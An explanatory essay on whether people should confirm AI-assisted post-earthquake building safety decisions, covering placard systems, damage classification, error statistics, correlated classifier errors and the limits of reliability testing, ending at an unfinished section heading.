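# Human confirmation of automated safety decisions: the case of earthquake-damaged buildings

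## What is decided about a building after an earthquake, and who decides?

In a post-earthquake safety evaluation, engineers, architects and building inspectors inspect buildings after a strong earthquake to decide which ones people may use. They work mostly on foot and on behalf of a local government, and post the result at the door on a placard: green for inspected, yellow for restricted use, red for unsafe. Computer programs that analyze satellite, aerial and street-level images now do some of the preparation. As these programs improve, public authorities may be tempted to let them choose the placard too, and would then have to decide whether a person must confirm the choice before it takes effect. The answer depends in large part on which decision the program is making and on the consequences of a mistake.

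In June 2026, two earthquakes of magnitude 7.4 and 7.2 struck Venezuela. They had killed at least 3,889 people by 10 July, according to Engineering News-Record's *On the Ground, Engineers Assess Damage in Venezuela Earthquake Zone*. *Al menos 7% de los inmuebles en Carabobo tienen etiqueta roja* (Díaz Pantoja, 2026) described hundreds of families in the state of Carabobo living with new cracks in walls, columns, ceilings and façades. Some slept outside their flats and others had moved in with relatives. At least 7 per cent of the buildings that inspectors had evaluated carried a temporary red label. A block of flats there might still be standing but have a crack in a ground-floor column. Aftershocks are likely, and the people in the car park want to know whether they can sleep upstairs tonight.

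### Four decisions

After an earthquake, the authorities first make two decisions about a neighbourhood. One is where to send rescuers. In California, whose system New Zealand and others have borrowed, an incident commander, often a fire or police officer, runs the response on the ground. The commander has to decide within hours and with little information. A crew digging at one collapsed building can't work at another, so after a wrong choice rescuers may reach trapped people too late.

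The other is which areas to inspect first, and with how many people. California's emergency office, Cal OES, runs a Safety Assessment Program (SAP) that supplies inspectors to stricken towns, and Cal OES's *SAP Coordinator Manual* (2023) gives this decision to a local coordinator, normally the building official, who is to make a first count of the damage as soon as possible. The old way is a "windshield survey": one employee drives and another counts the heavily damaged and destroyed buildings. Drones, aircraft and satellites can now supply pictures for the same count. The coordinator then converts it into a number of inspectors, using two rules of thumb from the 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles. About 30 per cent of inspections there ended in a red or yellow placard, and one person managed about 13 inspections a day. So:

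- inspections needed = expected red and yellow placards ÷ 0.30
- inspectors needed = inspections ÷ days available ÷ 13

Suppose the survey finds 600 buildings that look likely to get a red or yellow placard. The town then needs 2,000 inspections, and 16 people to finish them in ten days. If the survey missed a third of those buildings and counted 400, the town would ask for only 11 people, who would need 14 days. During the extra days, families would wait or go back in without advice. The order of inspection matters for the same reason. Inspectors check fire and police stations, shelters, pharmacies and food shops early, and after a catastrophe a coordinator may leave one- and two-family houses until last.

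Residents then want to know whether anyone may occupy the building. An inspector with local authority decides this, usually after a short visit. Inspectors from elsewhere typically take 48 to 72 hours to reach the field, and at Northridge the whole inspection effort took 12 days. The two possible mistakes have very different consequences. If the inspector clears a dangerous building, people may die in it during the next strong aftershock. If the inspector closes a sound one, a household loses its home for days or months, a shelter has to find more beds, and a shop that local people need stays shut.

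Deciding whether to repair or demolish a building takes longer, and outside an emergency the decision falls mainly to the owner, who hires engineers and weighs the cost. Many people confuse this decision with the previous one. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California, many took a red placard for a demolition order, and the authorities later added a line to the placard saying it was not one. Of the 350 buildings that inspectors marked unsafe in San Francisco, owners repaired 300 and 50 had to be demolished, according to Cal OES's *SAP Evaluator Student Manual* (2023). A mistaken demolition cannot be undone, but there is normally time to get a second opinion first, while the people in the car park do not have that time.

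### Rapid and detailed evaluation

The placards come from ATC-20, a procedure published in 1989. The Applied Technology Council wrote it with state and federal money for volunteer structural engineers and building inspectors, according to the council's *Placards and Evaluation Forms* page. Its first large trial was the Loma Prieta earthquake, a few weeks after it came out.

ATC-20 has three levels of evaluation, which differ mainly in the time spent at the building. A rapid evaluation takes about twenty minutes on average. Inspectors work in pairs. One stays at a safe distance to raise the alarm if necessary, while the other walks around the building, examines the outside from foundation to roof, and goes in if that is possible and looks safe. They use a form to rate a short list of conditions as minor, moderate or severe. These include partial collapse, a building off its foundation, a leaning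 storey, other structural damage, chimneys or parapets that might fall, and cracks in the ground. Severe conditions that endanger the whole building justify a red placard. Severe damage in one place, or moderate damage overall, may justify a yellow one.

If the building's condition is not obvious, a detailed evaluation follows. It takes one to four hours and looks more closely at the frame and the path that loads take to the ground. An engineering evaluation is more thorough and may involve breaking open finishes. It takes between a day and several weeks, and the owner commissions and pays for it.

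The wording of the placards is narrower than their colours suggest. A green placard is marked "inspected", permits lawful occupancy and records that the inspector found "no apparent structural hazard". It also has a box to tick if the inspector saw only the outside. A yellow placard describes the damage and restricts use of the building, with limits that range from not using the front door to entering only to fetch belongings. A red placard forbids entry without written permission from the authority. Some local governments let people in for ten or fifteen minutes under supervision to collect what they need.

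Inspectors need legal authority as well as professional skill to post these notices. Cal OES admits to its pool of inspectors only people with a licence or certificate that requires some understanding of how a structure carries load, and the building official, the city manager or someone acting for them must deputise these inspectors first. A placard posted without that authority is legally only a suggestion. At the federal level, Congress directed FEMA, the national emergency agency, in late 2018 to publish guidance on safety assessment by licensed architects and engineers. Owners can also make arrangements before an earthquake, and FEMA's *Guidance for Accelerated Building Reoccupancy Programs* includes a model agreement for the authority, the owner and the building's safety evaluator to sign.

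Similar systems are still spreading. In August, Pulzo's *Letreros de colores aparecieron en viviendas de Cali luego de terremoto* (2026) explained the red, yellow and green notices to readers in Colombia. Balboa News' *Panama Adopts Standard Post-Quake Building Checks* (2026) reported that in October Panama made a standard form for the initial inspection mandatory after an earthquake there.

### Damage and safety

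Turkey sorts buildings by damage instead of by permitted use, and the damage class then determines whether people may use the building. The environment and urban planning ministry, the Çevre, Şehircilik ve İklim Değişikliği Bakanlığı (2022), distinguishes undamaged, slightly, moderately and heavily damaged buildings, with further classes for those that have collapsed or need urgent demolition. People may use undamaged buildings and slightly damaged ones, which have fine cracks in paint, plaster and walls. A moderately damaged building has splits in its walls and fine cracks in its load-bearing members. Its residents may take out their belongings but may not live there until it is repaired or strengthened. A heavily damaged building has wide and extensive fractures in its load-bearing members and a loss of strength beyond repair. Nobody may enter a building in the urgent-demolition class,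 even to collect belongings.

The ministry says a damage survey records only what this earthquake did to the building. It does not establish what a larger earthquake would do, or whether the building can resist earthquakes at all. *Deprem Sonrası Hasar Tespit Yöntemlerinin İrdelenmesi* (Arslan, 2025) quotes a 2014 Turkish government circular that also requires surveyors to disregard damage from earlier disasters, neglect, and errors of design and construction. Under these rules, a block with rusted reinforcement and misaligned columns is correctly classed as undamaged if it shook only gently. Its residents would be wrong to treat that class as an assessment of the building's future safety.

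A building can also get a red placard because of a danger next door, whatever its own condition. After an earthquake in 2010, a 150-foot water tower in El Centro, California, stood on badly damaged supports. Inspectors drew a circle of one and a half times its height around it and put red placards on a duplex and an eight-unit apartment building inside the circle until the tower was gone. A program that measured the damage to both buildings perfectly would still have been wrong about whether people could occupy them, unless it also had data on the tower.

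ATC-20 addresses use more directly, but a green placard still describes a building only at the time of inspection. Cal OES notes that the placard does not bear the word "safe" and guarantees nothing about the next shock; an aftershock can damage a green building enough to change its placard to yellow or red. This is why inspectors write the date and time on it. Re-inspecting every building after each strong aftershock would exhaust the inspectors, so officials in Christchurch, New Zealand, chose nine typical buildings to watch and planned to re-inspect all buildings of a type if the one representing it got worse. The best-known warning against reading too much into a green placard also comes from Christchurch, where a building given a green sticker after the September 2010 earthquake collapsed in February 2011, killing 115 people, as EERI's *Post-quake Inspections Mislead Building Occupants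 in Christchurch* (2018) recounts.

Even in the narrow sense, how badly a building is damaged depends on whose method is used to grade it. Arslan took a column 30 centimetres square with a crack no wider than half a millimetre. One Turkish method, from the engineer Alper İlki's course notes, multiplies the area of each damaged column by a weight for the type of damage and divides by the total damaged area. For this column that gives (0.09 × 0.15) ÷ 0.09, or 15 per cent, which counts as slight damage. Under the ministry's definitions, a fine crack in a load-bearing member is moderate damage. In another of Arslan's examples, a building with a floor plan of 350 square metres has three columns with cracks between half a millimetre and three millimetres wide. Under İlki's method the damage is moderate, but under the national earthquake insurance pool's method it is slight. The pool's limit is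 one damaged column per hundred square metres of plan, or 3.5 for this building, and three columns fall below it.

Turkish authorities act on the ministry's classes, so whether a family can stay in its home depends on whether the damage is classed as slight or moderate. A program trained on past inspections that used one method will classify damage differently from inspectors who use another, even if it identifies every crack correctly.

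### Where AI enters

AI is currently best suited to making an early count of damaged buildings. Cal OES notes that an algorithm can compare images from before and after the disaster and very rapidly count the heavily damaged buildings. The result is usually a map of the estimated damage to each building or block, which a coordinator can use to decide how many inspectors to send and where they should start. *AI-Based approaches for post-earthquake damage assessment* (Namba, 2026) reviews systems that use not only satellite images but also ground-level photographs, drones and measurements of how a structure moved. It lists reliability and poor integration with actual decision-making among the remaining obstacles.

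A program could also be used later in the process, to propose a placard from an inspector's photographs or to issue the placard itself, perhaps as an entry on a public website that residents look up by address. The technical step from map to placard looks small, since both attach an estimate to a building. But errors about individual buildings can cancel out in a map's district total, while each wrong placard affects the people who live in that building. Suppose a map misses 100 badly damaged buildings in a district and marks 100 intact ones as badly damaged. The total is still exactly right, so the coordinator asks for the right number of inspectors. If the same output were used for placards, 100 families would go home to dangerous buildings and another 100 would stay out of sound ones.

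Inspectors can also correct errors on a map, provided they eventually visit the unmarked buildings too. But a town that is short of inspectors may send them only to the marked buildings. The program has then in effect given the unmarked buildings green placards, although nobody decided that it should.

### Names for the errors

A few statistical terms make these mistakes easier to discuss. As an invented example, suppose a program judges 1,000 buildings, of which 70 are really dangerous.

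| | Really dangerous (70) | Really safe (930) |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled dangerous** | 63 | 93 false positives |
| **Labelled safe** | 7 false negatives | 837 |

A false negative is a dangerous building that the program labels safe, and a false positive is a safe building that it labels dangerous. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of dangerous buildings that the program labels dangerous, here 63 out of 70, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of safe buildings that it labels safe, here 837 out of 930, which is also 90 per cent. The base rate is the share of all judged buildings that really are dangerous, here 7 per cent. It depends on the city and the earthquake, so improving the program does not change it.

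Real cases fit the table less neatly. Nobody can look up whether a building is actually dangerous, so studies usually compare a program's verdict with an inspector's, which may be wrong. They also have to decide whether a yellow placard counts as dangerous. In five cities after Northridge, inspectors posted 2,064 red, 6,606 yellow and 22,267 green placards. The base rate was just under 7 per cent if only red counts as dangerous, and 28 per cent if yellow does too. Two studies of the same program in the same city could therefore report quite different figures just because they classified yellow differently.

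### Three positions for a person

"Human oversight" can mean at least three arrangements, and they protect the residents of the cracked block to very different degrees.

With a human in the loop, the program's output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. The program might propose green for the block, but a deputised inspector would have to look at the case and sign before anyone posted the placard. A confirmation requirement is a rule that makes a named kind of decision invalid unless an authorised person confirms it. Under ATC-20 as it stands, the person who signs the placard has also walked round the building, whereas an inspector who confirms a program's proposal may have seen only photographs.

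In the second arrangement, the program issues placards without waiting for approval, while an engineer monitors them and can withdraw any of them. If the engineer is too tired or busy to intervene, or is asleep, the placards remain in force, whereas with a human in the loop the block would have no placards until someone confirmed the program's proposals.

A person may also review only totals, checking each evening how many placards of each colour the program has issued and changing its settings if the figures look odd. This can expose a serious fault, such as a program that gives every building in a district a green placard. It cannot identify a single block with a cracked column, and even odd totals are hard to interpret. After the Northridge earthquake, red and yellow together made up 29 per cent of the placards in the city of Los Angeles and 11 per cent in Santa Clarita. A reviewer could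 not tell from those figures alone whether Santa Clarita had less damage or more lenient inspectors.

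## Why does a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate still clear dangerous buildings?

The classifier is a program that sorts buildings into dangerous and safe. After a large earthquake it would judge hundreds of thousands of buildings, so even if it were right 99 times in 100, it would misjudge thousands of them.

### One earthquake worked through

Two earthquakes of magnitude 7.7 and 7.6 struck southern Turkey on 6 February 2023. Later that month Milliyet published the environment ministry's running count. Inspectors had found 105,794 buildings heavily damaged, collapsed or in need of urgent demolition. They had classed 24,464 as moderately damaged, 205,086 as slightly damaged and 407,786 as undamaged, which makes 743,130 in all. (The ministry had assessed 830,783 buildings, so the published classes leave out about 88,000.)

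Suppose the 105,794 are the dangerous buildings, and a program with 99 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity had judged the whole stock.

| | Really dangerous (105,794) | Really safe (637,336) |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled dangerous** | 104,736 | 6,373 |
| **Labelled safe** | 1,058 | 630,963 |

The program would clear 1,058 dangerous buildings. Buildings in the dangerous class contained 3.6 flats, shops or other units on average, so about 3,800 households and businesses could move back into buildings that might kill people. The occupants of another 6,373 buildings would stay out unnecessarily.

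Yet any single "safe" label is very likely to be right. Of the 632,021 buildings labelled "safe", 630,963 are safe, or 99.83 per cent. Statisticians call this share the negative predictive value. The positive predictive value, the share of "dangerous" labels that are right, is 94.3 per cent. A family considering only its own block might reasonably accept a risk of about 1 in 600 that the "safe" label is wrong. But the ministry would issue all 632,021 of these labels, and could be practically certain that people were sleeping in dangerous buildings because some were wrong.

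The number of dangerous buildings the program misses depends on which damage classes count as dangerous. If moderately damaged buildings, which nobody may live in until they are repaired, are included, it misses 1,303. The total also grew as the survey went on. *Kahramanmaraş Depreminde Hasar Tespit Çalışmaları Üzerine Bir Değerlendirme*, by two ministry engineers (Aydoğdu Gürbüz and Aslan, 2023), reports that by 12 June the three worst classes held 262,475 of 2,197,000 classified buildings. The same program would have missed about 2,625 of those 262,475.

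### How sensitivity and the base rate change the result

Two short formulas give the result for any city:

- dangerous buildings cleared = buildings judged × base rate × (1 − sensitivity)
- negative predictive value = safe buildings labelled safe ÷ all buildings labelled safe

The next table applies them to a city of 100,000 buildings, with specificity held at 99 per cent. Each cell gives the number of dangerous buildings that the program clears, followed by the negative predictive value.

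| Sensitivity | Base rate 1% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 200 (99.80%) | 1,000 (98.95%) | 4,000 (95.19%) |
| **90%** | 100 (99.90%) | 500 (99.47%) | 2,000 (97.54%) |
| **99%** | 10 (99.99%) | 50 (99.95%) | 200 (99.75%) |
| **99.9%** | 1 (99.999%) | 5 (99.995%) | 20 (99.97%) |

Where damage is rare, a program that misses one dangerous building in five has a negative predictive value (the share of its "safe" labels that are correct) of 99.80 per cent. A far better program in a badly hit city has a lower value, 99.75 per cent. An official who is told only the negative predictive value therefore can't tell whether the program is good or the earthquake was mild.

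The "dangerous" labels, by contrast, are less reliable when fewer buildings are dangerous. With 99 per cent sensitivity, they are right 96 per cent of the time when 20 per cent of buildings are dangerous, but only half the time when 1 per cent are. Inspectors who check the flagged buildings in a lightly damaged city would find half the warnings false, and might take later warnings less seriously.

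Base rates can differ widely within one disaster. By mid-February 2023, the ministry had found 46 heavily damaged buildings that needed demolition in Adana province and 11,922 in Gaziantep, according to Duvar English's *50,576 buildings need to be demolished urgently in quake-hit provinces, minister says*. Adana has about 451,000 buildings and Gaziantep about 306,000. The counts were incomplete, but they amount to about 0.01 per cent of buildings in Adana and 4 per cent in Gaziantep, so a single predictive value could not describe a program's performance in both provinces.

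### Why overall accuracy misleads

Developers often report accuracy, the share of all labels that are right. It is a weighted average:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

In the Turkish example, 14 per cent of the buildings are dangerous and 86 per cent are safe. A program with 99 per cent accuracy makes 7,431 mistakes, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which kind they are. They might all be false alarms, or they might all be dangerous buildings labelled safe, which would mean a sensitivity of 93 per cent. A program that labelled every building safe would be 86 per cent accurate across the region and, on the mid-February count, 99.99 per cent accurate in Adana.

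Sensitivity is a better measure, but it also averages easy cases with hard ones. Turkish survey teams have to judge from outside whether a building has visibly collapsed, shifted sideways at one storey or tilted as a whole, because going in would risk their lives. The milder classes of damage differ by millimetres. The government's 2014 circular, as cited by Aydoğdu Gürbüz and Aslan, classes a crack of 5 to 10 millimetres in a load-bearing masonry wall as moderate damage, and wide, extensive shear fractures above 10 millimetres as heavy damage. A program that works from images can hardly miss a heap of rubble, but it can easily misjudge a crack, which the image may not even show.

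In the June figures, 60,109 of the 262,475 buildings in the three worst classes had collapsed or needed urgent demolition, and the other 202,366 were heavily damaged but mostly still standing. Suppose a program recognises every building in the first group and misses one in ten in the second. Its sensitivity is 92.3 per cent, but all 20,237 buildings it misses are ones that a family might plausibly move back into. Recognising the collapsed buildings protects hardly anyone, because nobody would have moved back into them. The program's sensitivity would also be higher in a city where a larger share of these buildings had collapsed, even if it still missed one in ten of the heavily damaged ones.

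### When one mistake repeats

The 1,058 missed buildings are an expected number. How far the count in a real earthquake would differ from it depends on whether the mistakes are connected. A classifier applies the same learned rule everywhere, so if it mistakes one kind of concrete building with failed columns for a sound one, it is likely to do so wherever that kind of building stands. Inspectors also make mistakes, but their experience and alertness vary, so they are less likely to all misjudge the same kind of building. Some 8,000 technical staff worked on the Turkish survey in teams of two, so one person's repeated mistake could affect only a small part of it.

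Suppose a town has 1,000 dangerous buildings, 100 of each of ten types, and each building has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly labelled "safe". If the mistakes are unrelated, the town can expect 10 misses after an earthquake, and the chance of more than 20 is less than 1 in 500. Now suppose instead that each type has a separate 1 per cent chance that the program misses all 100 buildings, and that otherwise it misses none of them. The expected number of misses is still 10. But in 90.4 per cent of earthquakes (0.99¹⁰) the program misses no dangerous buildings, and in the other 9.6 per cent it clears at least 100.

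Real errors lie between these extremes, for people too. Turkish inspectors took the same ministry course and filled in the same forms, so they probably share some mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors at any two buildings, p the chance of a miss and n the number of dangerous buildings, the standard deviation of the number of misses is

√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

For the town above, the standard deviation is 3.1 with no correlation, 10.4 with a correlation of 0.01 and 31.6 with a correlation of 0.1. Even a weak correlation therefore increases it greatly when one rule covers a whole city.

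Running the program several times and taking a vote helps little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested ten copies of one language model as forecasters. Their errors were so similar that the ten had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6 per cent of the time, against 70.2 per cent for a single copy. Buying a second program from another company helps more, but different models also tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. Neither study used pictures of buildings, but image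 models trained on the same few collections of damaged buildings might well make similar errors too.

Even programs that have nothing in common can be expected to miss some of the same buildings. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the next will probably fail too. Suppose that 2 per cent of dangerous buildings are hard to classify, and that each of two programs misses half of these and no others. Each program then misses 1 per cent of dangerous buildings. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same building in 1 case in 10,000. Instead, both miss a quarter of the hard buildings, or 1 dangerous building in 200. In the Turkish example, 529 dangerous buildings would still be missed after adding a second program, compared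 with 11 if the errors were independent.

The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same pattern in conventional software. They had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The average failure rate was only 0.0007, but the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, as Butler and Finelli (1993) recount in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

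Researchers disagree about whether everyone should avoid using the same algorithm. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judges would. Raghavan is less worried in a later paper with Hedden, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which argues that the usual objections are weaker than they seem. That paper mostly discusses hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people end up without one whichever algorithms employers use. This argument doesn't carry over to placards, because the number of dangerous buildings a program can clear isn't fixed.

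They are right that a fault is easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions. If an engineer discovers that the program has wrongly cleared one block of a certain type, the authority can withdraw the green placards from every similar block the same afternoon. A tired inspector's mistake gives no such clue to where other mistakes are. But somebody still has to find the program's first mistake before the next strong aftershock.

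### The rule of three

Before an authority relies on a program, it will want evidence that misses are rare. Suppose that testers show the program n dangerous buildings and it misses none. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can reject any p that would make a clean run less likely than 5 per cent. The highest miss rate they can't reject is the solution of

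(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths. It is a good approximation when n is above 30.

| Dangerous buildings tested, none missed | Upper limit for the miss rate | Misses among 105,794 at that limit |
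|---|---|---|
| 37 | 8% | 8,578 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,058 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 106 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 11 |

A developer who reports that the program found all 37 dangerous buildings in a pilot has not ruled out a miss rate of nearly 8 per cent. To support a claim of fewer than one miss in 10,000, the program must identify 30,000 dangerous buildings without a miss for 95 per cent confidence, or 46,000 for 99 per cent. The same numbers appear in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. If the program misses one building, the number needed for 95 per cent confidence rises from 30,000 to about 47,000. A program that misses one dangerous building in 10,000 on average would pass the 30,000-building test only 5 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of that miss rate would still fail about one time in four.

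Enough test cases would be hard to find. Only dangerous buildings count towards the 30,000, and at the Turkish base rate testers would have to inspect about 211,000 buildings to find that many. Inspectors posted 2,064 red placards after the Northridge earthquake, so testers would need more than fourteen such earthquakes to reach 30,000.

The Turkish disaster alone supplied enough dangerous buildings, but they were not independent trials, because the same earthquake damaged them all and most local buildings are reinforced concrete. Suppose 30,000 test buildings fall into 300 groups of 100, and the program gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong. The test then contains only 300 independent trials, and the upper limit is 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent.

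Statisticians also disagree about how to use the limit. A planner who treats it as the expected miss rate in further calculations will be too pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when several such figures are combined. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a candid estimate instead of a conservative one, using a Bayesian approach in which the analyst states a prior belief about the miss rate and updates it with the test results.

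Choosing the prior is difficult. A prior that treats all miss rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n test cases without a miss, about a third of the rule-of-three limit. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that such "ignorance" priors can be dangerously optimistic because they add unjustified assumptions. A compromise is to state only the few beliefs one can defend and calculate the worst result consistent with them, as Salako (2025) does in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to test cases that may not be independent. This method seems sounder for decisions about people's homes, because a developer can't get a more favourable estimate by knowing little.

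### The limits of testing

One miss in 10,000 is a modest target by the standards of aviation, where regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flying hours. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test for such rare failures. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testers would wait 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 at once.

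Engineers had hoped to avoid this by voting among separately written programs. If each of three programs fails once in a million inputs and their failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. But to confirm independence, testers would have to look for joint failures, which are as rare as the failures the testers set out to measure. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur a thousand times more often than independence predicts, yet a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal one.

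Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure has a t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t) chance of running for a further time t without failure. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore 50 per cent. By the same formula, a classifier that missed none of 30,000 dangerous buildings in a test would have a 22 per cent chance of getting through the 105,794 in Turkey without a miss. To justify more confidence than that, an observer must have had good reasons for it before the test.

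A developer's record is one such reason, but a weak one. If five earlier products all met their target and nothing else is known, the chance that the sixth will do so is 6 in 7. Correcting the program after each failure has diminishing returns, because the common faults show up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so the count of trials without failure ought to start again after each one. This is a serious problem for a neural network, because retraining can change its output for any building.

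Proponents of this argument accept that testing can be useful. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. Because the reactor had other protection, the software was allowed to fail up to once in 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this limit. A placard program could in principle pass the same test with 3,000 suitable buildings. At that failure rate, it might still clear 106 dangerous buildings in an earthquake like Turkey's.

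Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second for hours, whereas a placard program handles a burst of images once every few years and can be tested on stored images at any time. The obstacle to testing it is therefore knowing the right answers, not computing time. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that inexpensive simulation had made very long tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now about how to decide whether an output is correct.

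Inspectors assign the reference labels used to measure a building classifier's accuracy. After the 1999 Marmara earthquake, residents of three Turkish provinces appealed against about a third of the damage reports, and officials accepted 86 per cent of the appeals in Kocaeli, 50 per cent in Sakarya and 42 per cent in Yalova. Training and forms have improved since then. But if even one reference label in a hundred is wrong, nobody can use those labels to establish a miss rate of one in 10,000.

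Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, make a more fundamental objection by rejecting the assumption that software fails with the same probability each time it runs. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run without fault for 35,040 hours and fail on 29 February 2020. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that such examples violate the conditions for using the model, and Littlewood and Strigini call the leap-day case a textbook sampling error. All three are right about the mathematics, but the next earthquake may expose a similar fault in the placard program, because it will strike buildings that differ from those in the test and that nobody can sample in advance. The objection therefore weakens the evidence from a clean test record and gives no reason to trust the program more.

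Daniels and Tudor would rely on disciplined development and on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. They point out that software developed to the aviation standard has never caused the loss of an airliner in passenger service by failing to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the record is impressive, but say it became known only after decades of flying, so it can't be used to certify a new system before its first flight. The approach would be even harder to apply to placards, because a proof needs an exact specification and nobody has written one for how a dangerous building looks in a photograph.

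The remaining option is to design systems so that lives don't depend on a failure rate that nobody can demonstrate. Johnson and Butler recommend this in *Design for Validation*, and British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s applied it by barring safety assessments from assuming that critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Anyone who needed a lower risk had to add separate protection. For a placard program, that protection would most likely be an inspector. An inspector who caught nine in ten of the program's misses would cut them from 1,058 to 106. But an inspector who catches nine in ten dangerous buildings in general may catch far fewer of those the program missed, because many of them will be hard to judge, especially from the same photographs alone.

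## What can an image not show about a building?

A program may clear a dangerous building because its training was poor, or because the damage does not appear in the picture. Developers can improve the training, but an inspector who checked the verdict against the same picture would also miss damage that the picture does not show.

### How programs turn pixels into a verdict

Many programs that analyze satellite images were trained on xBD, a public collection of images from before and after disasters. Annotators outlined each building on the earlier image, laid the outlines over the later one and gave each building one of four grades (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, *xBD*, 2019). "No damage" means the building looks undisturbed. Missing parts of the roof or visible cracks count as minor damage, partial collapse of a wall or roof as major damage, and complete collapse as destroyed. The collection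 holds 850,736 building outlines from 19 disasters, mostly storms, fires and floods.

*Robust Building Damage Detection in Cross-Disaster Settings Using Domain Adaptation* (Mouradi and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes the two stages of the winning entry in xView2, a competition based on xBD. The entry first uses the earlier image to find the pixels that belong to buildings. Then it stacks the two images, so that each pixel has six numbers (red, green and blue for each date), and calculates the probability of each damage grade at that pixel. To grade a whole building, Guo, Wan and colleagues, in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026), average the probabilities over the building's footprint (its outline on the map) and take the most probable grade.

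This kind of comparison needs a clear and fairly recent earlier image, which responders often lack. HASTE, a web platform from Microsoft's AI for Good lab, needs only the later image. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *HASTE*, describe two methods. In one, an analyst marks a few areas of background, intact building and damaged building on the new image. HASTE trains a small neural network on these examples and runs it over the whole scene, assigning each pixel to its most likely class. A full round of labelling, training and review takes one to two hours. HASTE then lays existing footprints over the result and calculates for each building

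damaged share = pixels in the footprint classed as damaged ÷ valid pixels in the footprint

If each pixel is half a metre wide, a building with a footprint of 400 square metres covers 1,600 pixels. If the network classes 480 of them as damaged, the damaged share is 30 per cent. Whether the system flags the building depends on the decision threshold, which is the damaged share required for a flag. The system would flag this building at a threshold of 20 per cent but clear it at 50 per cent.

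HASTE's other method uses a vision model already trained on other images, so no network is trained on the scene itself. The model converts each small patch of the scene into a list of numbers that describe its appearance, and HASTE averages these over each building's footprint. The analyst clicks on a few buildings to label them, and a simple statistical model scores the rest within seconds. Robinson and colleagues tested this method on xBD. With 1 per cent of the available labels, the best version scored a randomly chosen damaged building higher than a randomly chosen intact one about 84 per cent of the time. With half the labels, this rose to 92 per cent.

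Programs that analyze photographs taken on the ground usually detect particular signs of damage. *Deep learning-based automated damage detection in concrete structures* (Türer, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first classifies a photograph as showing the inside or outside of a building. It then identifies beams, columns and walls, and locates cracks, spalling (places where concrete has broken away) and exposed steel bars. The basic version grades the damage as "heavy" if it finds any exposed bar. Otherwise it adds up the signs it has found, weighted by kind, and grades the damage as zero, slight or medium.

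A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, needs no such list of signs. The user supplies the pictures and asks how badly the building is damaged. *Automated Wildfire Damage Assessment from Multi view Ground level Imagery* (2025) mentions a 2024 experiment in which Estêvão had GPT-4o grade earthquake damage on a standard European scale. *DisasterInsight* (Tehrani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pairs of satellite images from xBD. The models chose the right damage grade for 64 to 81 per cent of buildings, and the largest model did worst. Extra training on such questions raised two of them to about 90 per cent. These were small, openly available models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better, but they would still have only the same pictures to work from.

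### Damage under a roof that looks intact

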